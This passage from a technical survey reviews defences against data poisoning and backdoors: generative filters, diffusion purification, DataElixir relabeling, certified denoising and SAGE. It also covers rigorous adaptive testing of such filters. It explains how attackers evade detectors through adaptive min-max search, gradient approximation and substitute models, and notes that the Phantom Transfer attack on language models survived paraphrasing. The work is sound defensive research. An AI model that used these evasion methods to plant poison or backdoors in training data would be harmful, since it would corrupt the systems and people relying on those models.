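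When the attackers had full access, the classifier misclassified practically every image that the critic accepted. The inner maximization of a min-max attack searches for such points, so this is direct evidence that standard methods for making adversarial examples can find them for at least one generative poison filter. However, Anani and colleagues did not report training a model on the images. The digits kept their correct labels, and training on correctly labeled adversarial examples is a common way to make a classifier more robust, so the images might have done little damage as poison.

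### An autoencoder that checks the label

De-Pois needs thousands of trusted examples. Razmi and Xiong (2021), in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*, designed a filter called CAE+ that needs none. It scores each example by

α · (reconstruction error) + (1 − α) · (classification loss)

with α = 0.66. One autoencoder supplies the reconstruction error. A second one also learns to predict the label from its compressed code, and supplies the classification loss. Both train on the poisoned data, but the second stops early, after it has learned the general pattern of each class and, ideally, before it fits the poison. A statistical model then splits the examples into a low-error group and a high-error group, and the defender discards the latter. This avoids having to guess how much poison there is.

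The tests used SVMs that separated two classes, such as handwritten 4s and 0s. The attackers flipped labels, optimized the pixels to do the most damage, or mixed several methods. In the basic setting, each SVM trained on 100 clean examples and up to 10 poisoned ones. Without a filter, the strongest attack lowered the SVM's accuracy from 99% to about 60%, but with CAE+ it stayed close to 99%. CAE+ also did better than the other filters on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and automobiles, with up to 30% poisoned data.

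As expected, the reconstruction error did not reveal flipped labels, but the classification loss did. MagNet, an autoencoder defence designed for evasion attacks, ignores labels and failed against label flipping.

None of the attackers tried to avoid detection. Razmi and Xiong cite the clustered poison of Koh and colleagues as a reason nearest-neighbour filters fail, but did not test CAE+ against it. That would be a much harder test, because decoy parameters could lower the poison's classification loss and a tight cluster might be easy for an autoencoder to learn.

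### Altering examples instead of discarding them

Purification uses a generative model to move training examples towards the clean distribution. If Ψ(x) is the purified version of x, the attacker's problem changes from

maximize ℓ(θ; x, y) subject to s(x, y) < τ

to

maximize ℓ(θ; Ψ(x), y).

With purification, the attacker doesn't have to pass a threshold, because every example enters the training set. But the harmful part of a poisoned example has to survive the alteration. Purification also slightly degrades every example it processes, whereas a filter removes some clean examples and leaves the rest intact.

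Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, built purifiers from an energy-based model and a diffusion model. The energy-based version repeats a small step 150 times:

x ← x − η∇E(x) + √(2η) · (random noise)

Here η is the step size. Lowering the energy E makes the image more natural, and the noise helps remove the attacker's pattern. The diffusion version adds a moderate amount of noise and then removes it in 75 steps. Bhat and colleagues trained it only on the lower noise levels, which made it worse at generating images but better at restoring them.

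The tests used attacks from earlier work, including Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack that hides a faint trigger in images of one class. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned and no pixel value changed by more than 8 brightness levels, images carrying the trigger fooled an undefended classifier 44% of the time. Energy-based purification reduced this to 1.4% and diffusion to 1.6%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 92.9% with energy-based purification and to 91.0% with diffusion.

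However, ordinary JPEG compression reduced the success rate to 1.8% and kept accuracy at 92.9%, so the generative model added very little against this attack. It helped more on CINIC-10, a larger set of photographs, where the attack succeeded 19% of the time after compression, 8% after energy-based purification and 5% after diffusion.

Stronger poison was much harder to remove. When the attacker poisoned every image in the target class (10% of the training images) and changed pixel values by up to 16 levels, the attack succeeded 99% of the time without a defence. Purification lowered this to between 54% and 78%, depending on the version. The version that alternated between the two generative models worked best.

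Bhat and colleagues also tested one indiscriminate attack, NTGA, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11%. Energy-based purification raised it to 85%, and converting the images to greyscale raised it to 81%. Much of the harm therefore again lay in patterns that simple processing could destroy.

*ECLIPSE* (2024) focuses on indiscriminate clean-label poison. It proves that enough random noise largely drowns out any kind of poison. It expands a very small set of clean images to train its denoiser, and reports better results than ten other defences. But noise that drowns out a large change to an image also destroys much of the image, so the proof does not mean that purification can remove every kind of poison without unacceptable damage.

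All these methods rely on there being a clean image underneath the poison. The attackers in the 2018 paper by Koh and colleagues build poisoned points from scratch, so there may be nothing to restore. Purification also doesn't change labels, so an unaltered 7 that an attacker has labeled "1" would come out as a slightly blurred 7 with the same wrong label. Similarly, a newsletter that reads like advertising has no hidden pattern to remove.

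Computation time is a smaller problem. Purifying CIFAR-10 took Bhat and colleagues about 15 minutes with the energy-based model and 70 minutes with diffusion, on hardware where training one classifier took about an hour. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) describes even this as impractical for large training sets. Its method instead encodes each image with a limited set of learned codes, which should be too small to represent the poison. A decoder trained like a GAN then turns the codes back into a sharp image.

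### Correcting labels as well

*DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) combined detection, purification and relabeling. The defender first trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned data. A diffusion model then adds noise to each training image and removes it again, in five rounds, and the defender keeps ten versions from each round. The classifier labels all 50 versions. The label of a clean image should stay the same, but the label of an image with a backdoor trigger should change from the attacker's target class to the true class once the noise has destroyed the trigger.

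The defender then looks for a class in which unusually many images change their label, or change to unusually varied labels. That class should be the attacker's target. DataElixir replaces the suspicious images in it with purified versions and relabels them.

Zhou and colleagues tested DataElixir against nine backdoor attacks, with 10% of the training images poisoned. On CIFAR-10, DataElixir relabeled 97.9% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly relabeled 1.3% of the clean ones. The attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time, and accuracy was slightly higher than without the defence.

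Zhou and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the defence. Purification might leave traces of the trigger, and a model trained on purified images might learn to respond to those traces. The attacker therefore ran the trigger images through the same purifier before showing them to the trained model. The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time. But the attacker used knowledge of the defence only after training, and Zhou and colleagues did not test poison optimized in advance to survive purification.

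In another test, DataElixir's diffusion model had itself trained on images with the same trigger, and the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, probably because the model had learned to treat the trigger as part of a normal image. DataElixir still relabeled 85% of the poisoned images, but the remaining 700 or so, out of 50,000 training images, were enough to implant the backdoor. PureGen was less sensitive to poison in its own training data. After its energy-based model had trained on images poisoned by Narcissus at 16 levels, the same attack's success rate rose from 8.7% to 17.7%.

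DataElixir's search for a target class suits backdoor attacks, and Zhou and colleagues found that it also works with two or three target classes. Indiscriminate poison spread evenly over all classes might not make any class stand out, and DataElixir would then leave the poison in place.

There is some evidence about how purifiers hold up under direct attack, but it concerns evasion, where defenders use diffusion models to clean the inputs of a trained classifier. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that general-purpose attacks had failed against this defence because of unstable gradients, heavy memory use and randomness. An attack designed around these obstacles succeeded. This shows that a purifier can withstand general-purpose attacks and still fail against a more specialized one. It does not show that poisoning through a purifier is practical, because a poisoner would face the same obstacles and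 would also have to predict how the purified examples affect training.

### What a certificate for purification covers

*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) offers a guarantee that holds regardless of what the attacker knows. The defender adds random noise of strength σ to every training image, removes it with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, and trains a classifier. The defender repeats this many times with fresh noise and labels each test image by a vote across the classifiers.

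If the classifiers nearly always agree despite all the random noise, a much smaller change by an attacker cannot alter the result of the vote. Suppose the defender is confident that at least a share p of such classifiers would choose the winning label, with p above one half. The vote is then safe from any change to the training set smaller than

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The size of a change is the sum, over all the training images, of the distances by which the attacker moved them.

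This radius is small compared with real attacks. Suppose σ = 0.25 and all of 1,000 classifiers agree. Then p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives r = 0.25 × 2.46 = 0.62. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of one CIFAR-10 image by 8 brightness levels moves it by (8/255) × √3,072 = 1.74. The certificate would not cover the change to even that one image, and a typical attack alters hundreds.

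The certificate also applies only to changes in existing training examples, so it does not cover an attacker who adds new ones, as in the attacks by Koh and colleagues. It guarantees only that the vote matches the one on unpoisoned data, and that vote may be wrong. A larger σ enlarges the radius but lowers the classifiers' accuracy, which ranged from 92% down to 58% on CIFAR-10 depending on σ.

In experiments, the defence stopped attacks far larger than the certificate covers. It reduced the success of seven clean-label attacks to between 0% and 16%. One of these, Bullseye Polytope, surrounds the image that the attacker wants misclassified with poisoned images in the network's feature space. Its success fell from 100% to 4% or less at σ = 0.1, while accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points. A single training run was often enough to stop the attacks, but the certificate requires many.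 Some attackers knew which network the defender would start from, but the attacks came from a standard benchmark and did not take the denoising into account.

### Filtering and rewriting text

Perplexity filters for text work best against the crudest poison. Suppose ordinary messages have a perplexity of about 30, or 4.9 bits per word. A list of words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 5,000 has a perplexity of about 5,000, or 12.3 bits per word, so a perplexity filter would easily catch an attacker who sends such lists to a spam filter.

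The attacker can dilute random words with fluent text. A message with ten random words among 190 ordinary ones averages 5.3 bits per word, a perplexity of about 39, which may well be within the normal range. The defender could then score short passages separately. But an attacker who writes the whole message with a language model gets a low perplexity without special effort, because other language models also assign high probability to such text.

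A defender can also ask a language model to judge whether each example's label fits its text, which perplexity does not measure. The model might flag an ordinary newsletter labeled "spam", but it would be less likely to flag one that resembles advertising. If it reads one message at a time, it also cannot detect that 300 similar ones have arrived.

Paraphrasing is the text equivalent of purification. A generative model rewrites every example, and the defender trains on the result. Phantom Transfer, an attack on language models by Draganov and colleagues, survived paraphrasing. This suggests that the harmful signal did not depend on the exact wording, just as a wrong label does not depend on the fine detail of an image.

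### Two comparisons from 2026

Generative filters learn what clean data look like and treat everything else as suspicious. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) also uses examples known to be poisoned. On CIFAR-10, an expert verifies only 22 training images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on other photographs measures how similar each remaining image is to these 22. The image's score is a weighted average in which each verified poisoned image counts as 1, each verified clean one counts as 0, and more similar images get more weight. SAGE removes the image if its score is at least 0.5.

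In tests of three clean-label attacks, SAGE caught an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images among 50,000. It removed no more than 2% of the training set, and the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. It was less effective against four backdoor attacks, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time, down from around 90%. However, SAGE used only 22 well-chosen examples, while De-Pois would by default need 10,000 for the same task.

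Han and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that defenders can collect large sets of trusted data. In an earlier study they cite, 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels were correct. A generative model trained on trusted images that people had checked only by eye might therefore learn from poisoned images too.

The paper says it did not test an attacker who knows the verified examples while making the poison, and it makes no claim about that case. It argues that the case is unlikely, because the expert usually inspects the data after the attack. But an attacker without this knowledge could still make the poisoned images less similar to one another, so that two verified examples no longer represent the rest. Doing so might weaken the attack.

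In the stealthy regression attack by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, the attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence, and prepared the poison for an undefended model. The same poison got past several defences that work in different ways. If generative filters share this weakness, keeping their details secret would offer little protection.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean, which fits a Bayesian regression and judges each point's label against the model's uncertainty about it. In effect, it scores how well the label fits the input, p(y|x), rather than how common the input is. BayesClean did better than earlier defences when the poison was stealthy and plentiful, and unlike most of them, it can be used without knowing how much of the data is poisoned.

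### The tests side by side

Several of these attacks alter existing training images instead of adding new ones. For those, the percentages in the table are shares of the training set.

| Defence | Attack tested | Result | What the attacker knew about the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Pois | Four types, 20% poison | Sorted 78–93% of examples correctly; accepting everything would give 83% | Nothing |
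| De-Pois | Altered MNIST digits, no retraining reported | Critic flagged about 21% | Its design, with access to the networks or only their outputs |
| CAE+ | Label flips and optimized poison against SVMs, up to 10% (30% on CIFAR-10) | Accuracy on 4s and 0s stayed close to 99% | Nothing |
| PureGen | Narcissus, 1%, up to 8 levels | Success fell from 44% to 1.4–1.6% | Nothing |
| PureGen | Narcissus, 10%, up to 16 levels | Success fell from 99% to 54–78% | Nothing |
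| DataElixir | Nine backdoor attacks, 10% | Success averaged 1.5% on CIFAR-10 | Nothing |
| DataElixir | Purified triggers shown to the finished model | Success of 3–4.5% | Everything, but used it only after training |
| Diffusion denoising by Hong and colleagues | Seven clean-label attacks | Success of 0–16% | Nothing |
| Filters and paraphrasing for text | Phantom Transfer | The poison survived every defence tested | The defender knew how the attacker made the poison |
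| SAGE | Three clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, 1% | Success of at most 5% | Nothing |
| SAGE | Four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, 1% | Success of 13–46% | Nothing |
| Several regression defences | Stealthy poison by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues | The defences failed to stop the attack, and in some cases did worse than no defence | Nothing |

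## How to test a generative detector against an attacker who knows it

Most of the attackers in the tests above knew nothing about the defence. Researchers once tested defences against evasion in much the same way. Attacks described in four papers published between 2017 and 2020 then defeated more than 30 of those defences, at least in part. Several of the defences used generative models, and the ways they failed suggest how to test a poison filter.

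### Defences that passed their first tests

Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors of adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. All ten failed against an attacker who knew everything about them. Six did much worse than their designers had believed even when the attacker ignored the detector, because the attack on the classifier was stronger. One detector, which reads a classifier's internal features, caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack it caught 81%, while rejecting 28% of normal images.

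Another of the ten detectors estimates the density of a classifier's internal features, much as a generative filter would. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images had a higher density than the photographs they came from, although the attack was not designed to raise it. On MNIST, the detector worked until Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density to the attack. The attack then succeeded with changes a little under twice as large as before. An attacker who estimated the density from only 5% of the training data did equally well.

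They also tried a statistical test that compares whole sets of images. A set-level test worked well in the Gaussian example, but this one could not distinguish 100 adversarial MNIST digits from ordinary digits, or even 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from ordinary images.

A detector can also seem more secure than it is because the adaptive attack against it was poorly designed. One detector randomly switches off parts of the classifier and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with an objective that combined the classifier and the detector, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacks. Gradient search worked poorly on this objective because its terms varied too much in size. When they replaced it with the classifier's loss averaged over many random settings, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

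*MagNet* (2017) uses autoencoders to reject unusual inputs and to move the rest closer to normal data. Its designers trained it without adversarial examples and expected it to generalize well for that reason. They claimed security only against attackers who did not know the autoencoders' parameters. But an attacker can train similar autoencoders, as Carlini and Wagner (2017) showed in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained 32 and crafted images to pass all of them. To leave a safety margin, they set their copies to reject 1% of normal images, ten times MagNet's rate. The images defeated the defender's own autoencoders 99% of the time on MNIST and every time on CIFAR-10.

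The same paper broke APE-GAN, which purifies images with a GAN, by running an existing attack on the purifier and classifier together. On average, the purified images were further from the originals than the attacked images were.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference. Seven seemed strong because their gradients misled the attacker's search. One of these was PixelDefend, which uses a PixelCNN to replace each input with a more probable image nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at attack strength 8, and considered a direct attack impractical because the gradient vanishes inside the purifier. Athalye and colleagues ran the purifier as usual but computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged, which reduced accuracy to 9%.

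Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among the generator's own images. A perfect version of the defence would return these digits unchanged, and the classifier would misread them. The real version was harder to beat because its search is imprecise and changes the digits slightly, so the best attack succeeded only 45% of the time. Some of the measured security therefore came from errors in the search.

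By 2020 nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, but the attacks often had the wrong target. The generative classifier of Li and colleagues adds up four terms for each class. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of them, which measures how well the image's code predicts the label, differed much between classes. Attacking that term alone brought accuracy below 5%, and the detector caught only 10% of these attacks on CIFAR-10, even though they were not designed to evade it.

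Yin and colleagues tested their class-by-class detectors with an attack that raised the scores of all the wrong classes at once, but an attacker needs to fool only one detector. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class at a time, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another. Both versions were set to reject 5% of normal images.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that for any given attack, someone can build an insecure defence that stops it. A filter that stops every published poisoning attack could therefore still be easy to beat.

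### Recent advice

*TraceGuard* (2026) applies this lesson to poison filters. Once a filter relies on some feature of the poison, an attacker can add a constraint to the attack that hides that feature. *TraceGuard* therefore looks for features that an attacker cannot hide without making the attack much weaker. For a generative filter, the question is whether an attacker can avoid low likelihood without weakening the attack that much.

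Researchers disagree about how much of the testing can be automated. *Auto-ART* (2026) attributes the repeated failures to poor evaluation practice and offers a toolkit that chooses automatically among more than 50 attacks, including at least ten for poisoning. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no tool can replace an attack designed by hand. They point out that AutoAttack, a popular automated test, only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), on defences for language models, also recommends attacks specialized to each defence, and found that people were often still better attackers than programs. An automated test is a sensible start, since a filter that fails it needs no further testing.

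Checklists have the same limitation. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) provides one that researchers still use, but warns that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

### Setting the rules

A test should first state what the attacker knows. For the main result, the attacker should know the detector's design, weights and threshold, the clean training data, and the method for training the final model. A second test can withhold the weights and threshold, so the attacker must train substitute detectors on other data, as in the attack on MagNet. Testing against an attacker who knows nothing about the detector is useful only as a sanity check.

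The tester must decide separately whether the attacker knows the detector's random seed. The attacker has to submit the poison before the defender filters it, so the defender could train a new detector afterwards with a seed the attacker could not have known. Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know how a defence draws its random numbers, but not the numbers themselves. For a poison filter, it makes sense to report results both with the seed known and with it unknown, because the difference shows how much of the protection depends on keeping the seed secret.

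Athalye and colleagues also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computation. A defence that takes ten times as long to attack is no more robust if the attack still succeeds. This matters for diffusion detectors, where a tester might be tempted to stop the attack early.

If the detector relies on trusted data, the test rules should specify whether that data could contain poison. Han and colleagues report that a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector based on image frequencies perform worse than a random baseline.

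The tester should then fix the share of clean data that every filter discards, because a filter can always catch more poison by discarding more of everything. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting detection rates with 1% of normal inputs rejected. Poisoning researchers often use 5% of each class, as in the 2018 experiments and in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, a 2026 paper on poisoning malware detectors. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, DUO would catch about 30% of the poison at 1%, compared with 56% at 5%.

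### Three stages of attack

The attack can begin by targeting only the detector. The attacker takes mislabeled examples, random noise or blends of real examples, and alters them until the detector accepts them. This quick step shows whether the search works. If the attacker can't get even harmless outliers accepted, a later failure to find harmful ones is weak evidence that the detector is robust.

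The second stage tests the detector together with the learner. The attacker runs the min-max attack inside the detector's feasible set, the defender filters the mixture and trains on what is left, and the tester measures the error on new data. Tramèr and colleagues stress that a higher value of the attacker's objective should always mean a more successful attack. The min-max objective does not guarantee this, so the tester should generate many poisoned sets and choose the one that causes the highest error after retraining.

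In the third stage, the defender refits the detector on the poisoned data, and the attacker prepares for this by refitting its own copy of the detector during the search. If the defender changes the filter in response to any of these results, all three stages have to be repeated.

### What to measure

The share of poison accepted is easy to measure, but it is not the attacker's goal. The main measure is harm:

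harm = (test error after filtering and training on clean and poisoned data) − (test error after filtering and training on clean data alone)

Harm is the error with the filter and poison minus the error with the filter on clean data, so it excludes the filter's own effect on clean data. Suppose a model has an error of 12.0% on clean data without a filter, 12.4% with the filter, and 18.4% with the filter and poison. The harm is 6.0 percentage points, and the filter itself adds 0.4 points of error.

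An attack succeeds only if it raises the model's error after filtering and retraining. An attacker who submitted ordinary, correctly labeled messages would get about 95% of them past a filter that discards 5%, but would achieve nothing. In the 2018 paper, poison designed to pass the simple filters on MNIST-1-7 barely changed the error. The older "optimal" attacks also fail this test, because their harm disappears once the filter is switched on. Measuring error this way also detects a less obvious attack, in which rejected poison shifts the threshold so that the filter discards valuable clean data.

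When the attack is a backdoor, the tester should measure how often the trigger works rather than test error. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), which is about spoken commands, a few dozen surviving poisoned examples made the backdoor work much more often, while overall accuracy stayed at about 95%.

A tester should report the harm from the strongest attack against a filter. For evasion attacks, Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any of several attacks breaks it. A tester can do the same in the first stage, where each point passes or fails separately. In later stages, the poisoned points act together, so the tester has to compare whole poisoned sets.

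Harm also depends on the threshold, so the tester could set the filter to discard 1%, 5%, 10% and then 20% of clean data and plot the greatest harm at each setting. The attacker has to optimize the poison again each time, because poison designed for a loose threshold often lies close to the edge of the feasible set. A slightly stricter filter would remove that poison and look much more robust than it is.

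If a certificate exists, the tester should report how far its bound lies above the damage done by the best attack. The tester must measure both in the same quantity, which is training loss for the certificate of Steinhardt and colleagues.

### Checks on the result

These checks help distinguish a strong filter from a weak test.

- Run the attack without a filter. If it does little harm even then, the filter deserves no credit.
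- Compare the detector with simple filters and with random removal at the same discard rate. Draganov and colleagues included a control that removed a random 10% of the data. Random removal can be surprisingly hard to beat. Han and colleagues cite an evaluation of five criteria for picking out clean CIFAR-10 images, in which several did worse than random selection under at least one attack.
- If the detector was fitted on trusted, labeled data, check that the filter leads to a better classifier than training on those data alone.
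- Try label flips, which need no crafted inputs.
- Try random search. If it finds more harmful points than the gradient search, the gradients are misleading.
- Use several starting points, and increase the number of steps until the harm stops growing. When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps against the class-by-class detectors and used ten starts, accuracy fell by only about one more point, which suggested that their attack was close to its limit.
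- Average the gradients if the detector is random. One purifier deletes random pixels and fills them in again. Its accuracy under attack was 35% when Tramèr and colleagues used one random draw per step and 15% when they averaged over 40.
- Test the poison on a detector that the attacker never saw. If it fails there, the detector may still be weak, because such transfer attacks often fail against models that a direct attack would beat.
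- Repeat the training. In the study of spoken commands, ten filterings each left 54 poisoned examples in the data, but the backdoor's success rate still varied with a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of misleading gradients, two of which are easy to adapt to poisoning. Loosening the filter should not reduce harm, and removing the threshold should bring it to the unfiltered level. If either check fails, the search is faulty. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case, so passing these checks does not prove that the search worked.

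### An experiment to test the 2018 doubt

An experimenter who knows the true density of the data can test the two premises behind the doubt separately by comparing a perfect model with a learned one.

**Data.** Use a fixed language model to turn each IMDB review into 100 numbers. Fit 20 Gaussian clusters to each class, all with the same covariance. Draw new points from this mixture, with 20,000 for training, 20,000 for testing and 20,000 trusted points for fitting detectors. The new points roughly resemble the real ones, and their exact density is known. The attacker adds 600 poisoned points, or 3%, and may choose any 100 numbers for each, which is easier than writing a review that produces them.

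The learner in this test should be a linear SVM, because the min-max attack rarely harms neural networks. With a neural network, it would be hard to tell whether the filter had stopped the attack or the attack had never worked.

**Filters.** The test compares four conditions: no filter, the L2 and slab rules together, a normalizing flow fitted on the trusted points, and the exact density. Each filter discards 5% of the clean points in each class. The flow and exact-density filters reject a point if −log p(x|y) is too high or the label score log p(x|y) − log p(x) is too low. Without the label score, even the exact density would probably leave the attacker a wide choice of poison points, as it did in the Gaussian example. A flow suits this test better than a diffusion model because its scores and gradients are exact, so an attack cannot fail because of noise in them.

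The tester runs the min-max attack with decoy parameters. For the inner maximization, the tester tries a penalty, projection, and a search over the flow's latent codes, each from 20 starting points. The tester also tries random search and label flips, and tests every poisoned set made for one filter on the others. The tester then attacks five flows trained with different seeds, tries the poison on five more that the attacker has not seen, and repeats the attack with the flow refitted on the poisoned data.

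**Controls.** The L2 and slab rules must first fail, with a harm of at least 10 percentage points. Otherwise there is no problem for the flow to solve, and the experimenter should move the classes closer together. The experimenter should also test the search methods against the L2 rule alone, where a formula gives the highest-loss point. The same searches, run without the formula, should come within a few percent of its answer.

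The exact filter also allows a certificate, although its feasible set is not convex. If 20 clusters give a point a total density of at least c, at least one of them must contribute c/20 or more. Every point that the filter accepts therefore lies inside at least one of 20 ellipsoids, each centred on a cluster. Because the clusters share a covariance, the label score only removes parts of these ellipsoids along flat boundaries. Finding the highest-loss point in what remains of each ellipsoid is then a convex problem, and the largest of these losses is an upper bound on the inner maximization. The ellipsoids are only slightly too big. For well-separated clusters of equal weight, their radius would be about 11.4 standard deviations, compared with the 11.15 that the filter allows.

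**Reading the result.** The limits below should be fixed in advance. Three percentage points is a natural lower limit, because 3% poison could add at most about that much to the training error of a learner that minimized its number of mistakes. Ten points is more than half of the 17 that the same share of poison added on IMDB in 2018. If the error is near 15%, 20,000 test examples give a standard error of about 0.25 points, which is precise enough to tell these outcomes apart.

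| Harm with the flow | Harm with the exact density | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points or more | 10 points or more | Supports the first premise: a perfect model would not solve the problem |
| 10 points or more | 3 points or less | Supports the second premise: the attacker exploits the flow's errors |
| 3 points or less | 3 points or less | Counts against the doubt, if the searches passed their controls |
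| 3 points or less | 10 points or more | Unclear: the flow may be stricter by luck, or the search may have failed |

An intermediate result would mean that the filter helps but does not solve the problem. To test the second premise, the experimenter should also check that the exact density rejects most of the poison that passed the flow. Low harm with the exact density is convincing only if the certificate is also low, because otherwise the best attack could have been missed. If the flow does well, the next step is to repeat the test on the original reviews and then on images.
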